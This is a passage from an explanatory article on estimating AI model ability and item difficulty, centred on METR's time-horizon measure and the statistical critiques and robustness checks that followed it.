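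They also trained a predictor for each model, using the demand ratings and that model's past results. These predicted success on individual items better than predictors that used the raw text, through either embeddings or a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, which are the most relevant test for anyone adding items.

The approach assumes that the rubrics describe what makes items hard for language models. A rubric can't show that a question leaked into one model's training data, although the rating for unusual items is meant to help with this. The demands are also moderately correlated. When an item requires both knowledge and reasoning, a failure doesn't show which ability was missing, so separating the two depends on items that require only one of them.

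### Human time as difficulty

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a single rating, the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that an AI model completes half the time. Converted to the notation used here, the formula is

P = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's time horizon, so log t replaces difficulty and log h replaces ability. Each language model, rather than each item, has its own slope a. With a = 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

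Fixing difficulty in this way gives the scale a zero point and a unit. METR also doesn't have to estimate any item parameters from the models' answers, so it can fit each language model separately. The method therefore works with a small number of models, but it needs good human times.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human completion times for a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For the others, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.

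One curve covers tasks from a second to over 20 hours, so results on very short tasks affect the estimated horizon. METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve gentler, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper. Predictions for held-out tasks were best when all models shared one slope, as all items do in the Rasch formula.

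The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true time, and 80% of estimated times within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% was plausible.

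*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) reanalyzes the trend with the human times treated as uncertain. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

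### When time is a poor guide to difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by fitting an item-response model to METR's data from 26 language models. The model let difficulty rise with human time along any smooth curve, with extra variation for each task and each family of similar tasks.

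The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. For example, if difficulty rises by only 0.2 logits from 2 minutes to 30, a model that gains 0.2 logits can go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Where each doubling of task length adds 0.7 logits of difficulty, the same gain would lengthen the horizon by only 22%. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

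On held-out task families, the flexible curve scored better than a straight line on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The abilities in the flexible fit still matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly once Nguyen and Fithian put them on the same scale. METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

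Tasks of the same length also vary a lot in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on each task of that length.

Variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length matters more at higher success rates. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task of average difficulty. But if that variation has a standard deviation of 2 logits, the model's 80% horizon for randomly chosen tasks is only about 6.5 minutes. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian item-response model to estimate 80% horizons for randomly chosen tasks and got 0.8 minutes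 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15.

METR researchers replied that their simple curve already reflects the variation because it is fitted to all the tasks of each length, and Moss withdrew the claim that it describes only average tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's, while Moss's were a fraction of METR's. One likely reason for the difference is that Moss included tasks without measured human times. Errors in the estimated times for those tasks look like real differences in difficulty, so they widen the spread and shorten the 80% horizon.

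In some fields, human time hardly predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and another study that found time a weak predictor across a broad range of economic tasks. The horizon then loses its meaning. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 1.5 hours if the slope is 1 but about 3,300 hours if the slope is 0.05, even though it might be equally good at the work in both cases.

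*BRIDGE* (2026) reverses METR's procedure by estimating difficulty from models' answers and converting it into human time for tasks that nobody has timed. It found a roughly straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time on the benchmarks that had timings. If the flat stretch is real, a task in that range could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of tasks and human baseline.

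Measuring how long tasks take humans gets harder as models improve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the 228-task suite, and only about five of its 30 longest tasks had measured human times in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The relationship between time and difficulty may not stay the same for these tasks.

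### What each kind of information identifies

| Information | What it can identify | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | The size of model-by-item effects, without repeated trials | Probabilities and recorded answers have the same mean |
| Item text | The difficulty of items that no model has attempted | The link between text and difficulty holds for new items |
| Demand ratings | Separate abilities on scales that don't depend on the other models | The rubrics capture what makes items hard for language models |
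| Human time | A zero point and a unit for ability | Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time |

If a model's probability of answering an item correctly is 0.06 where the fit predicts 0.57, the gap directly shows a large negative δ, which a single wrong answer can't do. However, the gap may come from the prompt's wording rather than from the item.

The time people take to answer items could also help with translated benchmarks, where the models' answers alone can't show whether every item became harder or the models became less able. If native speakers took twice as long on the translated items, the translation would be the more likely cause of lower scores. A real loss of ability would be more plausible if they took the same time, provided that time is an equally good guide to difficulty in both languages.

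Evaluators can use each of these sources alongside the answers. METR's formula fixes each task's difficulty at its human time, so the estimate stays the same even if models' failures show that a ten-minute task is unusually hard for them. Nguyen and Fithian use human time only as a starting point, and can then adjust each task's difficulty to fit the answers. Text predictions and demand ratings can be used the same way, so that a bad prediction does less harm once enough models have attempted the item.
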